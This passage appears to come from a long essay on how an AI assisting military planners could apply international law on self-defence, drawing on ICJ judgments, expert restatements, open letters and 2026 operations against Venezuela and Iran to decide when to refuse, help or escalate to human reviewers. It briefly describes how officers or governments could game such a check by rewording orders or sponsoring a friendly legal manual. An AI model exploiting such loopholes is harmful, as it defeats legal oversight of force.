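| Attacked with its army, or sent armed bands whose attack is comparable | Armed attack | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | Yes, if the victim also asks for help |
| Armed and trained rebels | Use of force | Left open | No |
| Only funded rebels | Intervention, but not a use of force | Left open | No |

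The Court gave no number of troops or deaths at which a frontier incident becomes an armed attack. It also declined to say whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question.

The rules on helping an ally are easier for an AI to check. The ally must declare that it is under attack and ask for help. El Salvador did so publicly only in August 1984, almost three years after the American operations began. The United States also never sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter, which the Court took as a sign that the United States had not really believed it was acting in self-defence. Timing also counted against the claim of necessity, because El Salvador's army had defeated the rebels' main offensive months before the American measures began.

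The United States did not accept the Court's rulings. It argued that the Court lacked jurisdiction and stopped taking part in the case after losing that argument. In October 1985 it announced that it would end its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. After the judgment, it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Congress approved another $100 million for the contras. A new Nicaraguan government eventually dropped the country's claim for compensation.

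This history is less damaging to the Court as an outside authority than it first appears, because a government can leave the Court's jurisdiction but cannot withdraw the reasoning in a published judgment. An AI can apply that reasoning whether or not anyone can sue. But the history does cast doubt on whether a powerful state would ever build such an AI. American government lawyers still hold that any illegal use of force may justify self-defence, so an American system that followed *Nicaragua* would hold back from some operations that those lawyers consider lawful. The government's critics could not easily turn to American judges either, since the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the ICJ's judgments are not automatically enforceable in domestic courts.

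### Oil Platforms on proof and necessity

On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The following April a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the navy attacked more platforms. The United States claimed self-defence both times.

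In its judgment on the attacks, the ICJ (2003) placed the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence. It did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the American claim failed unless the evidence showed that Iran had. The judges found the satellite images too unclear and gave no weight to a Kuwaiti officer's description of the missile's path, made ten years later. Mines found near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had serial numbers that matched those of other Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines.

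This rule would make an AI cautious when the attacker's identity is uncertain. It may be too demanding for the first hours of a crisis, when a commander has to act on whatever evidence there is. A designer could soften the rule by letting the AI help stop an attack in progress, whatever its source, but requiring proof of the attacker's identity before the AI plans strikes on another country.

The Court also warned that many reports of an event may all derive from one source, in which case they have no more value as evidence than that source. Military AI systems that merge intelligence are especially prone to mistaking repetition for corroboration, because one mistaken report can reappear in a dozen databases. An AI applying the Court's approach would trace each report to its origin and count reports with the same origin as one.

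The United States argued that a state acting in good faith should have "a measure of discretion" in judging necessity. The Court rejected this and called the requirement "strict and objective". It noted that the United States had complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but never about military activity on the platforms. One platform was not in the original plan, and the navy had attacked it as a "target of opportunity". An AI could likewise check whether anyone had connected a target with the enemy's attacks before asking to destroy it.

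The April 1988 attacks on the platforms were part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The Court found the operation as a whole disproportionate to the mining of one ship, in which nobody died. The ruling supports having an AI assess whole operations, since an AI that looked at each target separately could approve every strike in a campaign that was excessive overall.

The Court left open whether the mining of a single warship could be an armed attack. It found that the smaller incidents, even taken together, did not amount to one, but it did not say when a series of minor attacks would. It also did not say exactly how much proof a state needs.

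The judges held by 14 votes to 2 that the attacks were not justified as necessary to protect American security, according to the ICJ's press release *Oil Platforms* (2003), but their findings on self-defence did not decide the case. They rejected Iran's claim for compensation because the attacks had not interfered with trade that the treaty protected. Green's *The Oil Platforms Case* questions both the Court's reading of the treaty and its method. An American lawyer could therefore argue that the passages on self-defence were unnecessary. But the Court has kept to the same requirements of necessity and proportionality in other cases, so this argument is a weak reason for an AI to ignore them.

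### The Wall opinion and Congo v. Uganda on armed groups

Israel defended the barrier it was building in the West Bank as a response to terrorist attacks. In its 2004 advisory opinion, the ICJ said that Article 51 recognizes self-defence against an attack "by one State against another State", and that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state. It added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled. It therefore concluded that Article 51 had "no relevance", although it accepted that Israel had a duty to protect its citizens by lawful means.

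An AI could extract either a broad rule from this passage, that only a state can commit an armed attack, or a narrow one, that a state cannot invoke Article 51 against attacks from territory it occupies. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized both. In a passage that the journal JUSTICE quotes, she could not see why an occupying power should lose the right to defend civilians at home. Because the Court relied on both grounds together, the opinion does not settle whether a state can invoke Article 51 when a non-state group attacks it from a foreign country it does not occupy.

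The Court left that question open the following year, in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). In 1998 Ugandan troops had moved deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from which rebels were attacking Uganda. The judges found no proof that the Congolese government was behind the attacks, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. The Court said it had "no need" to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. It added that taking towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from the border would not seem proportionate to cross-border raids.

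Uganda also argued that Congo had consented to the presence of Ugandan troops. Congo had allowed them to fight rebels near the border, but the Court held that this consent was limited to that area and purpose, and that Congo could withdraw it without formalities. An AI checking whether a state has consented to foreign troops should therefore record where the troops may go and what they may do there, and watch for any statement that withdraws the consent.

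The most damaging evidence against Uganda was its own High Command's order of 11 September 1998. The order listed five aims, and only one concerned anything that had already happened. The other four were preventive, and included denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory. An AI that helped plan the operation would probably have read this order at the start, whereas the judges at Nuremberg saw the German admiral's diary only after the war. Such early access is an advantage of placing a check inside the command, though officers who knew about the check would soon learn to write their orders differently.

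### Applying a ruling and predicting one

When the Court has already decided a legal question, an AI only has to apply the ruling to the facts, but when the question is open, it has to predict how the judges would rule.

In the easy case, a country is sending rifles to rebels in a neighbouring state. An ally of that neighbour claims collective self-defence and asks its AI to plan air strikes on the depots that hold the rifles. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so the ally has no right to respond with force, even at the neighbour's request. The AI should refuse unless someone shows that the country has done more than send weapons.

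In the hard case, an armed group fires 300 rockets at a city from across a border and kills forty people. The government there neither sent nor supported the group, and it has no control over the area. The city's government asks its AI to plan strikes on the launchers. The rocket fire is surely large enough to count as an armed attack, but the Court has never clearly decided whether it can count as one when no state is behind it.

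The text of Article 51 supports a yes, since it does not specify who must carry out an armed attack. Judges Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma also argued in Congo v. Uganda that a state may defend itself in such a case. The sentence in the Wall opinion weighs against a yes, as does the majority's decision to avoid the question a year later. Suppose the AI gives a 95 percent chance that the judges would find the attack large enough, an even chance that they would accept a group as the attacker, and an 80 percent chance that they would find the strikes necessary and proportionate. The chance that the strikes are lawful is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 38 percent. Most of the doubt is about whether a group can be the attacker, an open legal question that better intelligence would not settle. The AI should refer the decision on the strikes to the reviewers and tell them which question is open. Meanwhile,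 it can help shoot down the rockets, because that involves no force on foreign soil.

A prediction should also ignore limits on the Court's jurisdiction, just as it should ignore bribed judges and expected vetoes. Otherwise, a Russian AI asked in 2022 how the Court would rule on the invasion could have correctly predicted that it would never rule on it. The AI should instead predict what the judges would decide if both states had consented to the Court's jurisdiction and the judges had the evidence now available. It should also not try to exploit changes in the Court's membership. The General Assembly and the Security Council fill five of the fifteen seats every three years, and a government should not gain a right to attack because a sympathetic judge has joined.

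### Criticism of the threshold and of the Court's pace

Some experts reject the Court's threshold for an armed attack because a state could send small raiding parties or arm rebels for years, and its victim could not strike back across the border. Nolte and Randelzhofer concede that the victim may lack full protection, because the Security Council may never act. They defend the threshold anyway, arguing that forcible replies to every border incident could turn small clashes into wars, and they doubt that the requirement of proportionality is precise enough to keep replies small. The victim can still use force on its own territory.

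Judge Simma proposed a middle position in Oil Platforms. He would let a state respond to smaller attacks with limited force, subject to necessity, proportionality and immediacy, but would not let its allies join in. His position addresses a question the Court left open in Nicaragua, and it suggests a sensible rule for an AI, which would escalate the decision if the victim of a smaller attack wants to respond with force abroad and refuse if an ally wants to respond.

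The other main criticism is that the Court's rulings have fallen behind what states do. All four predate 2006, and governments have since claimed self-defence against armed groups in Syria and elsewhere. In *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019) write that most observers think the momentum is with those who would extend self-defence to attacks by such groups. But the three warn against talk of sudden turning points, since states have made similar claims for decades. According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, a new interpretation has to be generally accepted or an established practice before it can replace the old one. A few governments acting on it would not be enough, even if others failed to object.

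The effect on an AI depends on which rule its designer takes from the Wall opinion. More than a dozen governments joined the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria, most of them without the Syrian government's consent. An AI that followed the broad rule would have refused to help those without consent, while one that treated the question as open, as the Court did in 2005, would have escalated the campaign to human reviewers.

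## Using expert restatements of the law

The International Court of Justice rules only when a case reaches it, so many questions about self-defence have no judicial answer. International lawyers have tried to fill the gaps by writing expert restatements of what they understand the existing law to be. They can address a problem before it has led to a war, but they disagree on some of the hardest questions.

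### How the experts reached agreement

A 38-member committee of the International Law Association spent eight years on the report, working largely by email because the Association could not pay for them to meet. The chair, Michael Wood, and the rapporteur, Noam Lubell, prepared the drafts with help from other members and circulated them for comment. According to the published report, not every member supports every formulation. Lubell and Wood explain in *The ILA's 2018 report on aggression and the use of force* that the Association's 2018 conference commended the report but endorsed only four general conclusions, such as that states need political will more than new rules, so the endorsement does not cover the contested passages on self-defence.

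The Institut de Droit International voted paragraph by paragraph on *Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007), a resolution of ten short paragraphs on self-defence, and adopted it by 32 votes to none with one abstention. The record of the debate in Roucounas (2007), *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, shows how much members can disagree despite such a vote. One paragraph allows the victim of a minor attack to take "countermeasures", a term that international lawyers normally reserve for replies without force. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge who had dissented in *Nicaragua*, moved to replace the term with "responsive measures" and to delete a reference to police measures, so that a state could do more than police its own territory.

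Members backed the first change by 19 votes to 8 and rejected the second by 22 to 3. The final text still contains "countermeasures", apparently because the president had required both changes to pass. An AI that gave great weight to that word would be relying on a term that most voters had wanted to replace.

The Chatham House Principles came from a much smaller group. Chatham House, a London research institute, sent a questionnaire to a few academics and practitioners in Britain, discussed the answers with them at one meeting, and then had its own staff write the principles (Chatham House 2005). The published version, *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force* (2006), covers states defending themselves but not helping allies or rescuing citizens abroad.

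In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser until 2011, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups. They drew on discussions among government lawyers from several states, but he issued them under his own name. Under the Bethlehem Principles, an attack can be imminent even if the defending state does not know exactly where it will happen, and a state may act on the territory of another that is unable or unwilling to stop the group. Whether self-defence extends to attacks by such groups at all is, as O'Connell and colleagues put it, "one of the major debates of contemporary international law".

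For cyber operations, the main text is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which nineteen experts directed by Michael Schmitt published in 2017. They adopted rules by consensus and put their disagreements in the commentary. The manual represents only its authors' views, according to *Tallinn Manual*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-linked cyber defence centre that led the drafting. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* reports that legal advisers from more than 35 states attended a consultation on it.

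The University of Reading announced that Schmitt is directing a third edition of the Tallinn Manual, and CCDCOE has invited experts anywhere to suggest changes online. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) describes a contribution on settling disputes peacefully, presumably for that edition. The new edition does not appear to have been published yet, so a designer would have to use the 2017 text. Schmitt is also involved in the Lieber Institute's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which experts were still drafting in 2025.

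The newest general text, *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, is the easiest for a machine to use because it consists of 56 numbered rules with commentary. Graham (2024) explains that twelve experts produced the first rules and a smaller drafting committee revised them, partly in response to talks with government representatives. Yoram Dinstein, one of the two scholars who started the project, withdrew in 2023. The manual represents the views of the drafting committee, which by then had five members, three of them American.

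### Rules and recorded disputes in the 2018 report

Lubell and Wood list the points on which their committee generally agreed and those on which the report only records the state of the debate. The second list includes self-defence before an attack, self-defence against armed groups and the rescue of citizens abroad. Even on these topics, however, the committee sets some limits:

| Topic | What the committee leaves unsettled | Limits it sets |
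|---|---|---|
| Acting before an attack | Whether a state may strike first when an armed attack is imminent | Any such strike must be necessary and proportionate |
| Armed groups | Whether a state may defend itself against a group whose attack no state is responsible for | The victim may not use force against the host state itself, and needs a justification for each country it enters |
| Rescue of citizens | Whether an attack on citizens abroad is an armed attack on their state | If the rescuers expect to fight, the ban on force applies |

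The dispute over acting before an attack starts with the Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs", which seems to rule out striking first. The French and Spanish versions are less restrictive. The committee sees growing support for a right to act against manifestly imminent attacks, but no clear majority. It concludes that there "may be reason to accept" such action against a specific attack, based on "objectively verifiable indicators". An AI that summarized this as "striking first is lawful if an attack is imminent" would present a cautious suggestion as a rule. The Bush administration's broader claim to act against remote threats received "very limited support".

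The committee is more sympathetic to self-defence against armed groups. It points to the many governments that invoked Article 51 for operations in Syria, and reasons that a country may defend itself against an attack whoever carries it out. But a strike on a group's camp is still force against the country where the camp lies, so it needs a justification. If possible, the victim should first give that country a chance to stop the group. The committee treats the "unable or unwilling" test as part of necessity, so the test is an extra condition, not a separate right to use force.

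Evacuating citizens from general unrest may not count as a use of force, especially if the sending state asks the host state's permission and expects no fighting. Otherwise, under the prevailing view, only self-defence can justify a rescue without the host's consent or the Security Council's authorization. The self-defence claim is stronger when attackers choose their victims by nationality. The committee's example is Entebbe in 1976, where hijackers kept Israeli hostages after releasing most of the other passengers.

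These limits let an AI decide some cases without settling the underlying dispute. Suppose an armed group attacks from a country that had no part in the attack, and the victim state asks its AI to plan strikes on that country's army barracks. Lawyers disagree about whether the victim may strike the group, but even if it may, the committee's approach does not allow it to strike the host country's army. The AI can refuse that request and escalate a request to strike the group's own camp.

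### A border raid

Suppose thirty soldiers from a neighbouring army cross a border at night, kill six soldiers at a guard post and withdraw within an hour. The next morning, the raided country's government asks its AI to plan an air strike on the base the raiders came from. The AI first has to decide whether the raid was an armed attack.

Under *Nicaragua*, the raid may be a mere frontier incident. The claims commission for the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia held more bluntly that localized clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die (quoted in Graham). The Institut de Droit International requires "a certain degree of gravity" but does not say how much.

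The other texts set a lower threshold for an armed attack. The International Law Association committee finds that states treat small, lethal border attacks as armed attacks. It describes the threshold as "not markedly high" and would include most force likely to cause casualties. The Virginia-Georgetown Manual's rule covers deliberate force that causes casualties. The Chatham House Principles note that the Court's statements about gravity are "not generally accepted".

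Even if the raid was an armed attack, the strike still has to be necessary. The raiders have gone home, and bombing their base only to punish them would be retaliation, which the committee considers illegal. The answer therefore also depends on whether another raid is coming. Applied to the AI, the texts suggest these results:

| Authority | Was the raid an armed attack? | Strike if no further raid is expected | Strike if a second raid is about to begin |
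|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicaragua* judgment | Probably not | Refuse | Escalate |
| Institut resolution, 2007 | Probably not | Refuse | Refuse |
| International Law Association report, 2018 | Probably | Refuse | Proceed if necessary and proportionate |
| Virginia-Georgetown Manual, 2024 | Yes, if deliberate | Refuse | Proceed if necessary and proportionate |

The AI would escalate the question under *Nicaragua* because the Court left open whether the victim of a smaller attack may respond with force abroad. Under the Institut's resolution, the victim may take only countermeasures and the police measures strictly necessary to repel the raiders, so the AI could help defend the guard post but not bomb the base.

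The choice of authority therefore makes no difference if the raid was a single incident, but it matters a great deal to a country that faces repeated raids. A government that could choose the authority after the first raid could pick the one that gives the answer it wants, so the designer should fix the choice in peacetime.

The two permissive results are not equally secure. According to Lubell and Wood, the points still under debate include how large the gap is between a use of force and an armed attack, and whether defence may aim to prevent further attacks as well as stop the current one. An AI that helped with the strike on the basis of the 2018 report would be relying on the committee's preferred view of both questions. A cautious designer might have it escalate the decision instead.

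### Who the experts are

It may seem odd to let unelected experts restrain an elected government's armed forces. One reply is that they only describe rules states have already accepted. This holds for the ban on force itself, but less well for the threshold of an armed attack, where the experts have to choose between readings. A better reply is that a restatement has no power over an AI until a government or legislature adopts it. The elected body makes that decision, much as it does when it writes an engineering standard into a building code. Because it could choose the most permissive text available, someone other than the executive should have a say in the choice.

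The regional imbalance is harder to dismiss. Europe and North America supplied 31 of the 38 members listed in the 2018 report, or 82 percent, and none came from Africa, China or India. Seven members were British, five American and three German. Australia, Brazil, France, Japan and the Netherlands had two each, and one each came from Belarus, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Russia, Slovenia, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland.

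The national makeup of these expert bodies matters because the disputed rules affect countries differently. A wide right to strike armed groups abroad most helps states with long-range aircraft and most endangers weak states where such groups hide. The International Law Association committee records that Pakistan, Mexico and Turkey were among the states opposing a wider right to act before an attack. Members from Madagascar, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and several Latin American countries voted on the Institut's 2007 text, which sets stricter limits on replies to minor attacks. But one comparison cannot show that the membership caused the difference, and nationality is a poor guide to an individual's views. O'Connell, one of the five Americans on the committee, is a prominent critic of American claims of a right to use force.

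Governments also provide less evidence that could correct an expert bias on cyber operations. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, less than a fifth of the UN's membership.

Some experts have also advised governments, and may have carried government positions into their texts. The Bethlehem Principles are the clearest example because they grew out of discussions among government lawyers. Britain and Australia later drew on them to explain when an attack is imminent. If an AI counted the principles and those statements as separate support, it would count much the same opinion twice.

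But experience in government does not always make a lawyer compliant. As British Foreign Office lawyers in early 2003, Wood and another committee member, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, both advised that invading Iraq without a new Security Council resolution would be unlawful, and Wilmshurst resigned over the war. Former officials also know which facts a government has when it must decide. Requiring them to disclose their past clients would be more sensible than excluding them. It would also be sensible to avoid any text written mainly by lawyers for the state deploying the AI.

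### Acting only where rival texts agree

Experts tend to disagree where an AI most needs guidance. Lubell and Wood acknowledge that a single author might have been more categorical, but think the open questions reflect the debate accurately. A designer can use this disagreement by having the AI consult several texts and decide alone only where they agree. If an operation is unlawful under all of them, the AI refuses. If it is lawful under all of them and the facts are clear, the AI helps. Otherwise it escalates and tells the reviewers where the texts differ.

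In the border-raid case, the AI following this rule would refuse a strike after a single raid and escalate the decision on a strike meant to prevent a second. It would also refuse a strike on a weapons programme that might become dangerous in ten years. The Institut finds no legal basis for such preventive action, the Chatham House Principles require an actual or imminent attack, and the International Law Association committee finds very little support for using force before an attack is imminent.

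The AI would have to compare what the texts say about the particular case, because a broad phrase may not settle it. The Institut's members agreed, by 32 votes to none with two abstentions, that Article 51 applies "as a matter of principle" to attacks by armed groups. But they went on to describe two situations, one where the group is under a state's instructions, direction or control, and one where it attacks from an area outside any state's jurisdiction. For a group operating from an ordinary foreign country, the text says only that the country must cooperate with the victim. Roucounas records that several members had objected to an earlier draft because it seemed to deny a right of self-defence in that case. An AI should treat the Institut's text as leaving open whether the right exists there.

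Agreement among the texts is also weaker evidence when the same people worked on several of them. Wood contributed to the Chatham House study before chairing the International Law Association committee, and Wilmshurst worked on both. Two members of that committee, Eric Myjer and Tom Ruys, later joined the Virginia-Georgetown group. So did Gerhard Hafner and Natalino Ronzitti, who had voted for the Institut's resolution. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court refused to count several reports from one source as separate evidence, and a designer could likewise give less weight to texts that share contributors.

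Under this rule, each added text is another chance for disagreement, and with enough texts the AI would escalate almost everything. A government could even sponsor a manual that defended its own position and then argue that the experts were divided. The designer should therefore keep the list short, choose texts from different institutions and set strict conditions for adding one. Because disagreement leads only to escalation, a sponsored manual could at most send a forbidden operation to reviewers and could not get it approved. That protection would disappear if the reviewers had to follow the government's legal opinions.

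### Open letters by scholars

A restatement cannot show whether a particular government was really under threat, because its authors finished it before the crisis. Scholars can, however, apply the law to a new war in an open letter. Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) reports that experts from across the United States published such a letter on 2 April 2026 about the American and Israeli attack on Iran. The signatories included professors, former government legal advisers and former military lawyers.

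The full text, in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), calls the attack a "clear violation" of the Charter. The signatories accept that a state may respond to an "actual or imminent armed attack", which favors the government because the 2018 report leaves open whether an imminent attack is enough. They found no evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent, so their conclusion would also follow from the stricter view that requires an actual attack. In NPR's *Legal expert discusses an open letter* (2026), Weiner, a signatory, says that Iran had threatened the region for decades but that no credible evidence showed an imminent attack. The signatories' conclusion is partly a judgment about facts, which they made without access to secret intelligence.

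The letter appeared 33 days after the attack began, much faster than a judgment or a report that takes eight years, but the General Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine within a week. Individual scholars can publish sooner, and the letter mentions several who had already reached the same conclusion. An AI that waited for a hundred signatures would still be waiting when the war started, though it could still reconsider its help with later operations.

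A letter is also a poor measure of how many experts agree, because people who disagree or are unsure do not sign it. The Iran letter was limited to experts based in the United States. Stanford FSI's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) describes a consensus that the attack was unlawful. It responds to the scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had suggested that the mild or even supportive reactions of some Western governments reflected dissatisfaction with the existing law. Their argument is partly about whether governments still support the rule, and counting how many professors agree cannot settle that.

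Organizers can also word a letter to attract signatures, and a rival state could promote or forge one. An AI should therefore not refuse to help with an operation because of a letter alone. If it can verify the signatories and the letter makes a specific legal argument, that would justify escalating the legal question and asking the government for the missing evidence. In the Iranian case, that would mean evidence that an attack was about to begin. The absence of a letter should not affect the AI's judgment, since scholars may not have noticed a small war or may be afraid to criticize their own government.

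## Comparing the authorities on the same wars

More than a hundred American scholars condemned the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, while the Security Council condemned only Iran's strikes on its neighbours. An AI's judgment of a war can therefore depend on which authority its designer chose. This section compares the authorities on six uses of force: NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Libyan air campaign of 2011, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026, and the attack on Iran the following month.

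The Brennan Center mentions Venezuela and Iran in its account of military AI, but that does not show which requests any system handled in either operation. The results below are inferences about what a restrained AI should have done if planners had asked it for help.

### The raid on Caracas

The raid followed months of pressure. From September 2025, American forces attacked boats that Washington accused of smuggling drugs, reportedly killing at least 104 people. In mid-December President Trump ordered a "total and complete blockade" of sanctioned oil tankers entering or leaving Venezuela, according to *Venezuela* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, a group that monitors the Council. The General Assembly lists blockading a state's ports as an act of aggression, so an order to stop the tankers should have set off a legal check even before the raid.

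Early on 3 January 2026, the United States sent more than 150 aircraft to disable Venezuela's air defences so that special forces could raid President Nicolás Maduro's compound. The soldiers took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York to face drug and weapons charges. Venezuelan officials at first counted at least 80 dead, including civilians, and the interior minister later said at least 100 had died. No American troops died.

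The Council met two days later. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, called the raid a "law enforcement operation" based on long-standing indictments. He said that there was no war against Venezuela and that Maduro had not been a head of state. Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* collects the statements from the meeting.

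Law enforcement is not one of the Charter's grounds for using force. South Africa's representative pointed out that a state may not arrest people on another state's territory without that state's consent. Maduro's disputed election would matter if a rightful government had invited the troops, but Waltz did not argue that. An AI checking for an authorization, an armed attack or an invitation would have found none and should have refused.

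The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had approved the raid on narrower grounds. The National Security Council had asked it only about domestic law, so its lawyers declined to reach "a definitive conclusion about how international law would apply", in a passage the Church of the Brethren quotes. But they acknowledged that the UN regards forcibly removing someone from another state as an exercise of force. According to KEYT, a California television station, they also noted that commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces. Just Security argues that such concessions undercut any claim of self-defence.

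An AI tied to the national interpretation would therefore have found an approval that did not say whether the action complied with the law on the use of force. It could easily have mistaken that approval for a finding that the action did comply. In *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters*, Lee argues that following the Charter's procedures, including sending an Article 51 letter if the government invokes self-defence, would not be onerous.

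Governments disagreed about the raid in the Council. Colombia, Russia, Eritrea and Uganda called it aggression, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico condemned it. France said it went against the ban on force. Britain reaffirmed its commitment to the Charter but did not say whether the raid complied with it. Argentina praised the operation. The Council had discussed the growing tension in October and December, but it adopted no resolution on the raid's legality.

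*General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) reports that the Assembly did not take the matter up either. In the closest precedent, when American troops removed Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in December 1989, three permanent members vetoed a condemnation in the Council, but the Assembly adopted a similar text nine days after the invasion. Nothing in the law had changed by 2026 to make such a raid more acceptable. An AI could show its reviewers the Panama resolution as evidence of how governments once judged a similar act, but the resolution is not a finding about Venezuela.

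The African Union and members of the European Union called for respect for international law without directly criticizing the United States. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain jointly rejected the raid as contrary to basic principles of international law, but theirs was a statement by six governments, not by a regional organization. Security Council Report also records that several analysts called the raid illegal and questioned whether drug trafficking could count as an imminent armed attack.

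### The attack on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked about twenty Iranian cities and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian media reported that one strike killed at least 85 people at a girls' school. American and Iranian negotiators had just finished a third round of indirect talks and were preparing for another. Iran fired on Israel and on American bases in the Gulf the same day.

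The United States defended the attack in the Council that afternoon and again in a letter ten days later. At the meeting, Waltz described Iran's missile programme and nuclear ambitions as a "grave and mounting danger", according to the UN account reprinted in Iran Watch's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (2026). That phrase describes neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. Israel's representative said the operation was necessary to protect Israeli civilians and complied with the Charter.

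The letter made a broader case. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Waltz gave four main reasons:

- The campaign was "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had reported to the Council in June 2025.
- The United States was also defending Israel.
- Iran and groups it backed had attacked American personnel more than 100 times between 2021 and 2024.
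- Any judgment about whether the threat was imminent had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979.

The claim of an ongoing conflict matters most, because a state already lawfully defending itself need not wait for a new attack before each strike. But the claim holds only if the earlier fighting was lawful defence and force was still necessary in February 2026. The United States had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) called those strikes collective self-defence, but also said they had advanced the US interest in "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme".

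Just Security calls the ongoing-conflict argument a red herring, because the United States had not shown that Iran had committed an armed attack against it or Israel. Iran did fire missiles at Israel in 2024, but the International Law Association committee considers retaliation for a finished attack illegal.

An AI could also check the letter against the order of events. One stated aim was to keep commerce moving through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. But Iran blocked the strait in response to the strikes, as Global Observatory's *The General Assembly’s Role in the Hormuz Crisis* (2026) notes, so the blockade cannot have justified the first strikes. The letter also cited Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme. Trump had claimed that the June strikes "obliterated" the nuclear sites, as Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*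 reports, so an AI should have asked for evidence of what had changed in the eight months since.

Most Security Council members did not explicitly condemn the American and Israeli attack on Iran, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). On 11 March, the Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states and determined that these attacks broke international law. It does not mention the American and Israeli attack, as Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026) points out. A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire won only four votes, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026).

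Resolution 2817 concerns Iran's attacks on its neighbours. It could support a request to help Bahrain shoot down incoming missiles, but it did not make the attack of 28 February lawful. An American AI could misread the resolution as approval of the war on Iran.

The Gulf states later sought UN permission to use force to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The drafters removed that permission from the resolution before the vote on 7 April, but China and Russia vetoed it anyway, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The remaining text encouraged states to coordinate "defensive" efforts, which an AI should not have treated as an authorization to use force even if the resolution had passed.

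Since 2022 the Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days. It discussed the Hormuz veto on 16 April, 47 days after the war began. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Assembly discussed another veto, of a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. A debate is not a finding by the Assembly, so an AI that counted speeches for and against would be treating them as a vote that never took place. Global Observatory had urged members to use Uniting for Peace, as they did in 1956 when Britain and France blocked the Council over Suez. Gaston suggests that the Assembly, too, missed an opportunity by not adopting a resolution.

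The veto only partly explains these silences. Gaston lists two vetoes in the Assembly's 2025–26 session, one on Gaza and one on Hormuz, and neither blocked a condemnation of the raid on Caracas or the attack on Iran. Members may have expected an American veto, or they may have preferred not to vote against the United States, a reason that would remain even if the veto were abolished.

Regional bodies concentrated on Iran's retaliation. The Gulf Cooperation Council held Iran fully responsible for the strikes on Council members. The Arab League's observer called those strikes unprovoked and criticized Israel for refusing nuclear inspections. Neither statement settled whether the original attack was lawful. The American scholars' open letter addressed that question on day 33.

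After a ceasefire in April and a peace memorandum in June, a drone hit a Singapore-flagged ship in the strait on 25 June, and another hit a Panama-flagged tanker at about the same time. The United States bombed Iran's coast the next day, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*. An AI should have checked the US strikes separately from the earlier fighting. If the attacks on the ships counted as armed attacks on Singapore and Panama, under the *Nicaragua* judgment the United States could respond on their behalf only if they had asked for help.

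### The six cases side by side

The table's verdicts apply to each operation as it stood when force began. "Permitted" and "forbidden" mean the authority's decisions or published rules support that answer, and "silent" means they give no usable answer. The times run from the first use of force to the first usable answer. "Already published" means the relevant rules existed before the operation.

| Use of force | Security Council | General Assembly | Regional organizations | International Court of Justice | Expert restatements |
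|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 24 March 1999 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Forbidden, already published | Forbidden, 19 years later |
| Iraq, 20 March 2003 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Forbidden, 15 years later |
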